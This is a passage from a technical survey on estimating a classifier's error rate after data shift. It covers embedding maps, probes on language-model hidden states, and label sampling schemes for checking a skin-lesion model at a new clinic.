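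Medical evidence is harder to interpret because several properties of the data tend to change at once. In the melanoma study by O'Brien and colleagues, ISIC differed from HAM10000 in colour and also had very few melanomas, so either could have caused the error in the estimate.

The usual remedy is to estimate the new class frequencies. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proposes robust estimators of these frequencies, which turn out to be the same as the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports consistently better estimates on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs than expectation-maximisation, a standard method. Neither result shows that estimating class frequencies would work if the camera changed as well.

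A change in how often the network predicts each class can also be a warning, as in the radar study by Zang and colleagues, but it is ambiguous in a clinic where the true class proportions may have changed too.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network give the wrong answer while a person sees nothing unusual. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an altered image may stay inside a tested region if it keeps the characteristics of the original data. The map then assigns it the low failure rate of the ordinary images around it, so the estimate is too low.

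Other researchers have looked for altered images by measuring how far the images' embeddings lie from the training data. This check is broader than a box on ten dimensions, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test either check on altered images. An adversary who knows about a check can try to avoid it. The number of altered images depends on what someone decides to do, so it is hard to predict from test-set frequencies.

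### A new population and faulty data

Leest and colleagues' main experiments deal with changes in the population and faults in the data that happen together. Their method has three steps:

1. Reproduce the fault in the labelled test records. If 60% of current records have no age, delete ages from the test records until 60% of them have none, and fill the gaps in the way the live system does.
2. Run the model on these damaged records and compare its answers with the known labels.
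3. Reweight the results so that the columns unaffected by the fault match the current population.

The researchers added faults to real tables of data in which the population had already changed. When values were missing, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Method | 12 public datasets | Music subscribers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
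| Ordinary reweighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Correcting for both changes was best in all three columns, but only slightly better than the alternatives for loans. On another measure, the F1 score, assuming no change was more accurate for loans.

In another experiment, the researchers introduced four faults at once and gave the method information about only some of them. The estimates improved as the method received information about more of the faults, so even partial records of the faults are useful. The researchers did not test the method with a wrongly identified fault.

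A clinic could try the same approach with an embedding map. If a new camera washes out colours, its engineers could imitate this in the labelled test images, measure the failure rate in each leaf again, and weight each leaf by the share of the new patients' images that fall in it. The estimate should be only as good as the imitation of the camera.

Sometimes the labelled data are a skewed sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive-care records in which the outcome is known only if a doctor ordered the relevant blood test within 12 or 24 hours. In its simulations, older patients have a higher risk but are less likely to have a recorded outcome. Correcting only for the new hospital's mix of patients, or only for who got tested, can give a wrong estimate of performance. The failure rates in an embedding map would have the same problem if its test images came only from lesions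 that worried a doctor.

### A retrained network

An embedding map works only for the version of the network it was built from. Suppose someone swaps dimensions 17 and 803 of the embedding, along with the final-layer weights attached to them. The network's answers and confidence scores stay the same, but a tree that compares dimension 17 with 2.0 now reads the wrong value and will send images to the wrong leaves.

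Retraining changes much more than the order of the dimensions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using distances in DinoV2's embedding space to detect foreign images gave a false alarm rate of 0.9% before fine-tuning on the single-kind datasets and 25.4% after. Updating only the final layer leaves the embeddings unchanged but still changes the network's answers, so the recorded failure rates become out of date.

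Values may leave their old ranges after an update, which would raise the unknown share, but this is not guaranteed. A safer check is to store the embeddings of a few test images and recompute them periodically. If the embeddings have changed, the developers can run the labelled test set through the new network and fit a new tree. The old labels are still valid, so this requires only computing time.

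### Can familiar data give a warning in advance?

Chou and colleagues looked for measurements on familiar images that predict how well a network will cope with new classes. They treat the embeddings of each class as a cloud of points and measure its shape. The radius R is the cloud's spread relative to its centre. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network compresses the clouds inefficiently. For P classes, these are related by

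N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)],

where N is the number of randomly chosen directions needed to keep the classes separable at least half the time. With two classes, a radius of 1, a utility of 0.9 and an effective dimension of 10, N is about 11. Halving the effective dimension halves N. Compressing the clouds therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it went with worse performance on new ones.

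Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with varied training settings, keeping test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer on the labelled images of CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy. In their poster, which reports five designs, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for CIFAR-10 accuracy.

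The researchers next compared pairs of published networks that had the same design but different weights. In one pair, the newer weights had higher ImageNet accuracy (81% versus 78%) but a lower effective dimension (8.6 versus 11.1). On photographs of aircraft, accuracy after training a new final layer was 43% with the old weights and 26% with the new ones. Where the geometry gave a clear prediction of which network would do better, that prediction was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Picking the network with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, although that figure seems to cover all 20 designs, not just those with a clear prediction.

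The success rate also varied with the network's design. It was 80 out of 99 for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, but for vision transformers, a newer design, it was only 12 out of 27, which is no better than chance.

This kind of warning can help a developer choose between networks, but it doesn't estimate the error rate. It applies to new classes with a newly trained final layer. When Chou and colleagues instead tested the original classes with noise, changed brightness and similar corruptions, the geometric pattern no longer held, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. They suggest that heavy compression is a sign that a network relies on shortcuts, but did not test this directly. A low effective dimension might be a reason to distrust a low unknown share, since compressed embeddings leave less room for unfamiliar inputs to stand out.

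### Direction of the error

The table refers to the tree's optimistic estimate of the overall error rate, which counts unknown inputs as correct.

| Shift | Usual error in the estimate | Does the unknown share rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Night images or low resolution | Too low | Usually |
| Foreign images | Too low | Sometimes, but feature collapse can hide them |
| New classes in familiar-looking images | Too low | Often not |
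| A misleading cue stops working | Too low | No, if the cue itself is familiar |
| A class the network often gets wrong becomes more common | Too low | Little or not at all |
| A class the network often gets wrong becomes rarer | Too high | Little or not at all |
| Deliberately altered inputs | Too low | Not if they stay inside tested regions |
| A new population and faulty data | Either | Depends on the fault |
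| A retrained network with an old map | Either | Unpredictable |

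## Can a language model's hidden states predict its error rate?

A language model's hidden states can help identify its wrong answers, at least on the kinds of task where someone has already checked its answers. There is much less evidence that they give an accurate error rate on a new task. Most studies report only how well a method ranks answers. In the clearest test of an estimated rate, the estimate reflected less than a third of the drop in performance.

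### Many hidden states instead of one embedding

An image classifier computes one embedding per image. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The closest equivalent of an image embedding is the last layer's hidden state at the latest token, because the model uses it to choose the next token. But an answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and no single hidden state necessarily reflects whether the whole answer is right.

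Researchers therefore have to choose a layer and a position, or combine several. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states over tokens and concatenates three layers from each of its model's four passes through the layers, giving 24,576 numbers per answer.

Dividing the space into regions still works with hidden states. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. The method groups the hidden states into k-means clusters, then fits a tree-based model to predict errors from the clusters and the moves between them. On handwritten digits and spoken commands, the tree-based model ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC over 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5.

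For language models, researchers more often use a probe, a small classifier fitted to the hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged.

### What counts as correct

Free-text answers are harder to check than multiple-choice answers. For short answers, *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, as the label. A wrong answer can score well if it shares words with the reference, as "Not Thomas Edison" does with "Thomas Edison". Averaging these labels also gives the mean overlap rather than an error rate.

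*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels based on word overlap with labels from a second language model acting as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUC. But judges also make mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions, and the judge rejects 5% of its right answers and accepts 10% of its wrong ones. The measured error rate is then 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 90% = 22%, and a probe that predicted the judge's labels perfectly would also give 22% instead of 20%.

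*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) distinguishes whether a program is correct from whether the model's own yes/no verdict on it is correct. The two error rates can be far apart, since a model could be bad at writing programs but good at judging them.

The error rate also depends on how the model produces its answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics. The model got 47.5% of problems wrong when it answered each one once, and 41.7% wrong when it took the majority vote of five answers. A probe fitted under one setting would therefore need new labels for the other.

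### From a probe to an error rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, using the same settings as in deployment, and record whether each of its answers is right.
2. Save the hidden states at several layers and positions, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
3. For each layer and position, fit a logistic regression that turns the hidden state h into a probability of being right, p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Keep the one that works best on held-out questions.
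4. Use held-out labelled questions to adjust the probabilities so that they match the observed frequencies.
5. Run the model on M unlabelled questions and average the probabilities:

error rate ≈ 1 − (1/M) Σ p(h).

Lugoloobi and colleagues use a version of the first four steps. They adjust the probe's raw scores with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. All answers to the same question should stay on the same side of each split, like images of the same patient.

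A probe that reads the end of the question can produce an estimate before the model writes anything. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a probe cut an evaluation from about 47 minutes to three.

Unlike the embedding map, a logistic regression assigns a probability to any hidden state, however unfamiliar. It has no tested regions, so it cannot report an unknown share as a warning. It also assumes that answers with a given score are right as often as they were in testing, much as the map assumes that each region's failure rate stays the same.

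Averaging the predicted probabilities of error works better than counting predicted errors. If every question has a 30% chance of a wrong answer, a count with a 50% cut-off misses all the errors. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) mostly count predicted errors. They predict these errors from the text instead of hidden states, and evaluate their estimates only by how well the estimates rank 15 cities or product categories. The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were further apart.

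### Good ranking with a wrong average

Suppose a probe assigns these probabilities to five answers on a new task:

| Answer | Probability of being right | Same probability minus 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Estimated error rate | 15% | 60% |

The true error rate is 60%. In both columns, every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, so both have a perfect AUC of 1, but the first column's estimate of the error rate is 45 percentage points too low. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gave all five answers a 0.40 probability of being correct would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, but its estimate of the error rate would be exactly right.

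Some studies report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the average predicted probability is used to estimate the error rate, the estimate can be off by as much as the square root of this score. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a small Qwen3 model and 0.121 for a larger one. Even the better score guarantees only that the estimated rate is within 35 percentage points of the true one, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

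### Estimated and observed rates

Liu and colleagues do compare the two rates. They wanted to track a language model's abilities during training without repeatedly running long tests. Their probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden states of every layer as input while the model processes a question. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the probe's average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe.

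They then damaged the model, a partly trained version of OLMo3-7B, by adding random noise to its weights. The table shows their published scores converted to error rates. The naive estimate is the undamaged model's error rate.

| Version | Observed error rate | Probe's estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 50.2% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| Light noise | 54.2% | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Heavy noise | 70.8% | 54.4% | 50.2% |

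With light noise, the probe's estimate was off by about 4.5 points, slightly worse than the naive estimate. With heavy noise, it was off by about 16 points and the naive estimate by about 20. In both cases, the probe's estimate rose only about 30% as much as the true error rate. Its ranking barely worsened, though, and even under heavy noise the AUC of a probe trained on the undamaged version fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

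Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe underestimates the drop, and recommend it as a warning signal that needs few resources. The test is also narrow, since about four-fifths of the pooled questions come from one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The questions also stayed the same while the model changed, whereas in most deployments the model stays the same and the questions change.

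*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) tested ways to estimate a language model's accuracy on whole tasks, using four early models on MMLU. Boosted decision trees trained on tasks with known accuracy were off by about 4 to 7 points. Average confidence was off by 5 to 8 points, and ATC, the threshold method that often did well on images, was off by 20 to 25. But for the two OPT models, predicting the average accuracy of the training tasks was slightly better than using the trees. This could be because weak models score close to chance on every exam, so the average is hard to beat.

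The most accurate estimates come from *Operadic consistency* (2026), which uses the model's answers rather than its hidden states. It measures how consistent a model's answers are on multi-step questions, then fits a line relating consistency to accuracy across eleven models. When used to estimate a twelfth model's accuracy, the line was off by 3.0 points on average over four datasets. The largest error was 13.1 points, on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset.

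Like Ng and colleagues' line, this one requires other models' accuracy on the same dataset, so it can help with a new model but not with unlabelled questions.

### Do probes work on new tasks?

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reported that probes trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct transfer poorly between tasks. It compared the probes with guessing and with a method based on the model's output probabilities. The second comparison is more demanding. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.60 on a new task beats guessing, but it is of little use if the output probabilities already give 0.65.

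Later measurements also show a large loss when a probe is moved to another dataset. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the AUC of a hidden-state probe fell by 0.299, which would take a probe from 0.85 to 0.55. A probe based on how evenly the model spreads its attention over the text lost only 0.131. A plain average of those attention measurements, with no training, did as well as the transferred probe.

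Even a change in who wrote the answers can affect a detector's performance. *Circe* (2026) tested two existing detectors on answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct, and their AUCs on four benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. One detector had been trained on ready-made answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, but it did little better than chance on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA.

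One interpretation is that probes learn cues specific to a task. A probe trained on trivia might learn that the model tends to answer questions about obscure films incorrectly, which doesn't help predict its errors in algebra. The other interpretation is that language models have a general internal signal of whether their answers will be correct, and that a probe trained on varied enough questions can find it.

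Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, provide the best evidence for a general signal. They took hidden states at the end of each question, before the model answered, and computed the average for questions it got right and for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a question's score is its position along that direction. They found the direction using trivia questions only. For comparison, they trained a predictor on embeddings of the question text from a separate model. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models:

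| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems in words) | 0.50 | 0.57 |

For the other five models, the text-only predictor was better than the direction on trivia but nearly always worse on the new factual questions. The direction evidently captures something about the model that isn't in the wording of the question. But the direction failed on GSM8K for every model, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

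The study also found evidence for task-specific cues. When the researchers learned separate directions from the smaller datasets, most were nearly at right angles to each other. The directions should have been similar if each dataset had exposed the same general signal.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning rely on different internal mechanisms. But the trivia direction worked well on simple sums, so the important difference may be whether the answer takes several steps. Results from Lugoloobi and colleagues also suggest this. When they let GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reason for longer about mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe reads the hidden state before the model does the reasoning that decides its answer. A non-linear probe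 still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that, on problems from a school mathematics competition, probes predicted how hard students found each problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Difficulty for humans is therefore a likely source of misleading cues, because it may predict a weak model's errors well but become a poor guide once a model has learned to solve the hard problems.

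Srey and colleagues tested 19 kinds of internal measurement on seven datasets. Raw hidden states were among the best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but much of that advantage disappeared on other datasets. Compressed summaries, such as how much the hidden states vary, held up better. More complex probes generally did worse when the dataset changed, as we would expect if they learned more task-specific cues. On longer texts about people, cities and films, some probes were close to chance.

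The evidence fits a mixture of the two interpretations, with a shared signal for short factual answers and many cues that each work on only one task. But even a general signal wouldn't be enough to estimate the error rate, because the offset that turns a score into a probability could change while the direction stayed the same. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the models got between 46% and 80% of the city questions right but only 11% to 44% of GSM8K. An offset fitted to one of these tasks could easily be wrong for the other, and the researchers tested only the ranking.

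### Comparing circuits instead of hidden states

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) questions whether hidden states are the right thing to compare. Two networks can produce nearly the same embeddings on familiar data through different internal computations, then behave very differently on unfamiliar data. The researchers therefore compare circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that produce a network's answer for each class.

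The alignment score compares circuits extracted separately for each class and each kind of training data. It is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. If these averages are 0.75 and 0.25, the score is 0.5.

The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. Across 48 classifiers, each trained on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. The best of three standard measures of similarity between activations reached 0.58, but the researchers applied those measures to numerical summaries of the circuits, so the comparison did not directly test ordinary embeddings.

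Banerjee and colleagues also report an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 for ATC. The 2.1 figure warrants caution because an alignment score needs some conversion to become an accuracy, and they write that errors in percentage points apply only to three of the other methods.

Their objection is weaker against a probe or an embedding map than against a comparison of familiar data, because the first two use the hidden states of the operating inputs. If a change of route alters neither an input's embedding nor the final layer, the answer stays the same. The alignment score uses only the training data. It can help a developer choose between networks before deployment, but it doesn't change with the inputs a deployed network receives, so it can't show that the error rate has risen since last month.

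## How many labels does it take to check or correct an estimate?

About 20 labels from the new clinic are often enough to show that an estimate is badly wrong, and a few hundred can replace the estimate. Unlike any label-free method, having experts label a random sample of the operating data also lets us calculate how far off the resulting error rate is likely to be, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

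### Labelling a random sample

The plain approach is to draw n operating inputs at random, have experts label them, and count the share e that the network got wrong. The standard error of that share is

√[e(1 − e) / n].

For an error rate of 16%, this gives:

| Labels | Standard error | Average estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.3 points | about 6 points |
| 100 | 3.7 points | about 3 points |
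| 400 | 1.8 points | about 1.5 points |
| 1,600 | 0.9 points | about 0.7 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. If the clinic only wants the error rate for a fixed archive of N images, and n of them are labeled, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1). With 400 labels from an archive of 2,000, the standard error is 1.6 points instead of 1.8.

The last column helps in judging how useful a label-free estimate is. Over the 15 cases that O'Brien and colleagues tested, the tree's optimistic estimate was off by about 9 percentage points on average, and the networks were wrong on about 15% of the images. About eleven random labels would have given an equally accurate estimate. The best class-by-class confidence correction that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested was off by 2.9 points on average, about as accurate as using 100 labels at an error rate of 16%. These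 are averages, though, and someone without labels can't tell whether their own estimate is one of the accurate ones.

Checking an estimate can take fewer labels than replacing it. In the worst melanoma case, the optimistic estimate was 11.7%, but the network was wrong on 41.1% of the images. If a clinic had labelled 20 random images and decided to distrust the estimate if the network got six or more wrong, it would have caught the problem about 89% of the time. If the estimate had been right, this check would have raised a false alarm about 2% of the time.

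Small error rates are much more expensive to confirm. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a rule for showing that a failure rate is below a limit p₀. Choose a margin d, label at least

n = (z / d)² × p̂

random inputs, where p̂ is the measured failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and accept the system if p̂ is below p₀ − d. For a limit of 5%, a margin of 2 points and a failure rate of 2%, this takes 192 labels. Dividing all three percentages by ten raises the number to about 1,920.

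The rule relies on an approximation that is poor when errors are few, so an exact bound is safer in those cases. For example, five errors in 192 labels is an error rate of 2.6%, which passes the rule, but an exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound slightly above the 5% limit.

The miss rate for melanomas is even harder to measure, because only images of melanomas provide information about it. In ISIC, 1.8% of the images show melanomas, so a random sample of 100 would include about two. Measuring a 40% miss rate with a standard error of 5 points takes 96 melanomas, which means labeling about 5,400 random images.

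### Choosing which inputs to label

Embeddings can reduce the number of labels needed by helping to choose which inputs to label. The simplest way is to use them to divide the operating data into groups, label a random sample from each group, and average the groups' failure rates, weighted by group size. This is the same calculation as the embedding map's, but the failure rates come from the operating data instead of the old test set, so the estimate is right on average even if every failure rate has changed.

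Dividing the labels well makes the estimate more precise. The best division gives each group labels in proportion to its share of the data times √[e(1 − e)], where e is the group's expected failure rate. Here is how that would divide 200 labels in the four-leaf example, guessing that the network fails on half of the inputs outside the tested regions:

| Region | Share of operating inputs | Expected failure rate | Labels if random | Labels if targeted |
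|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1% | 60 | 19 |
| B | 25% | 8% | 50 | 44 |
| C | 20% | 24% | 40 | 56 |
| D | 15% | 60% | 30 | 48 |
| Outside | 10% | 50% | 20 | 33 |

If the expected rates are right, targeting reduces the standard error from 2.9 to 2.2 points. Random labelling would need about 350 labels to match that. But if leaf A's failure rate is really 15%, its 19 labels are too few, and the standard error is 3.2 points, slightly worse than the 3.1 from random labelling.

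The same thing happened in an experiment with confidence scores. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) spent only 20% of the labels on the most confident 80% of a network's answers, and 40% each on the next 10% and the lowest 10%. For handwritten digits like those in the training data, the variance was 20% to 38% of the variance from random labelling. They then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, so that the network made confident mistakes, and the variance rose to about three to four times that of random labelling.

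That is about what we would expect if confidence were unrelated to errors. With equal failure rates in all three groups, the variance would be 0.8²/0.2 + 2 × 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random labelling. Putting very few labels in a large group because it looks safe is therefore risky, since it assumes what the labels are supposed to check.

Li and colleagues proposed using the embedding instead. Their method looks for a small sample whose embeddings are distributed like those of all the operating data:

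1. Divide the range of each embedding dimension into 20 sections, and record the share of operating inputs in each section.
2. Start with 30 random inputs.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to the recorded ones, as measured by cross-entropy.
4. Repeat the third step until the labelling budget runs out, then label the sample and count the errors.

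Over 20 experiments, the estimate's variance was between 38% and 71% of the variance with random labelling, and 51% on average. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of random labels, so the method needed about half as many labels to reach the same variance. The experiments included low-resolution photographs and a steering network whose camera images the researchers had darkened or partly blocked. However, the method matches each dimension separately, so a sample can have the right shares on every dimension and still contain the wrong combinations of values across dimensions.

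### Looking for failures

Developers also want to find errors that they can learn from, and a random sample from an accurate network contains few. One solution is to label suspicious inputs more often and give each of them less weight. Suppose 200 of 2,000 operating inputs look suspicious, and a clinic labels 50 of them and 50 of the other 1,800. It finds 30 errors among the suspicious inputs and 3 among the rest. The error rate in the labeled sample is 33%, but suspicious inputs make up only 10% of the data, so the estimate is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 6% = 11.4%. Such estimates can jump when errors turn up among inputs that didn't look suspicious. Here, one more error in that group would raise the estimate by 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 points for one more among the suspicious inputs.

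In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) introduced an adaptive version called DeepEST. It chooses 80% of the inputs to label using clues from inputs already chosen, such as low confidence or an embedding far from the training data, and the other 20% at random. They tested it on five image classifiers with 200 labels each and reported that it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing methods, with about the same precision.

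Their detailed results are less favourable. The version guided by confidence found 23 times as many errors as random labelling on two networks that classify digits, but only about 2 to 7 times as many on the other three. Its estimates were less precise than those from random labelling on all five networks, with a mean squared error 1.2 to 7 times as large. A version that combined confidence with embedding distance gave more precise estimates than random labelling on three of the five, but it found only 2 to 9 times as many errors.

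Three years later, the same researchers compared eight ways of choosing which inputs to label, using nine image classifiers and two steering networks (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024, *DeepSample*). Most gave about equally good estimates, but DeepEST and another failure-seeking method did worse. Sampling within groups was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and plain random labelling was in 12. The researchers write that the 2019 embedding method was never in the top three, but their table ranks it there several times, including first for steering. On the hardest image dataset, the embedding method's error did not fall steadily as the number of labels grew.

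Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, provide a recent independent test. They used 17 language models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe, and compared 13 ways of choosing 200 inputs. The table gives typical estimation errors in percentage points. The two guided methods use a score for how unusual an input's embedding is for its predicted class:

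| Task | Random | Spread-out groups | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate code | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Technical debt | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Vulnerable code | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.3 |

The method in the middle column picks centres spread as widely as possible over the range of scores, assigns each input to its nearest centre, and labels a random sample from each group. Its gains are equivalent to saving about 22% to 46% of the labels. Asgari and colleagues found that embedding-based scores generally worked better than confidence for estimating accuracy, while confidence-type scores were useful for finding errors. They did not test the 2019 method, so the claim that it halves the number of labels has less support than the smaller savings from grouping.

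### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a label-free estimate with a random sample of labels. It measures how far the label-free predictions were off on the labelled inputs, then corrects the estimate for the whole batch by that amount. For the embedding map, let f(x) be the recorded failure rate of the leaf that input x falls in, and let y be 1 if the network was wrong and 0 if it was right. For M operating inputs, n of them labelled, the corrected estimate is

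error rate ≈ (1/M) Σ f(x) − (1/n) Σ [f(x) − y],

where the first sum covers all the operating inputs and the second only the labelled ones.

In the four-leaf example, the map gives 16.1% plus an unknown share of 10%. The formula needs a prediction for every input, so we again guess that half of the unknown ones fail, which makes the label-free estimate 16.1% + 5% = 21.1%. The clinic labels 200 random inputs. The map predicts 38 errors among them (19%), but the network made 50 (25%). The map was 6 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 21.1% + 6% = 27.1%.

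The labelled sample alone would have given 25%. The corrected estimate is higher because, according to the map, the sample happened to contain slightly easier inputs than the full batch.

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the map is wrong. If every recorded failure rate were 10 points too high, the first average and the correction would both rise by 10 points, and the increases would cancel. If the map predicted no errors, the formula would reduce to the error rate of the labelled sample.

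A bad map makes the estimate less precise. With 200 labels, the standard error is 2.9 points for the labelled sample alone. It falls to 2.4 points when the map's failure rates are right and rises to 3.3 when they are unrelated to the actual errors. Users can limit this loss of precision by multiplying all the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, chosen from the labelled data, so that a useless map gets little weight.

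The correction saves more labels when the map better distinguishes inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The share of labels saved is about the same as the share of the variation in errors that the map explains. In this example, the leaves explain 29% of the variation, so the correction saves about 29% of the labels. If the network had the same chance of failing on every input, even a perfect map would save nothing.

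The labelled inputs must be a random sample of the operating data, not just the lesions that doctors sent to pathology. The clinic also needs one set of labels to fit the map and a separate set to correct it.

### A procedure for a new clinic

A hospital could combine these methods as follows:

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate before looking at any results, with a separate limit for missed melanomas.
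2. Run the image archive through the network and the map, and read off the estimate and the unknown share.
3. Label 20 to 50 random images. If the network makes far more errors than the map predicts, stop relying on the map's failure rates.
4. Spend the remaining labels by region, with more for unknown images and for regions that are both common and error-prone. Keep a reasonable number for large regions that look safe.
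5. Accept the network only if the upper end of the new estimate's range is below the limit.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 25%. The map's range of 16.1% to 26.1% includes values on both sides of that limit, so the map alone can't show whether the network passes. If 200 targeted labels give an estimated error rate of 21.1%, the 95% upper bound is 24.7% and the network passes. With 200 random labels and the same estimate, the upper bound would be 25.8%, and the hospital would have to label more images.

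The result applies only to the conditions in which the images were collected, so the hospital has to repeat the check when its cameras, its patients or the network change. The FDA's 2025 request for public comment doesn't require a hospital to label any particular number of images.

Small, regular samples can also catch changes that nobody noticed. Labelling 20 random images a month would usually reveal a disaster like the melanoma case within a month. A rise in the error rate from 16% to 26% would take about three months to reach two standard errors. The map can show the change the same day if it moves images into worse regions or outside the tested ones, and the hospital could then label more images before the next monthly sample.
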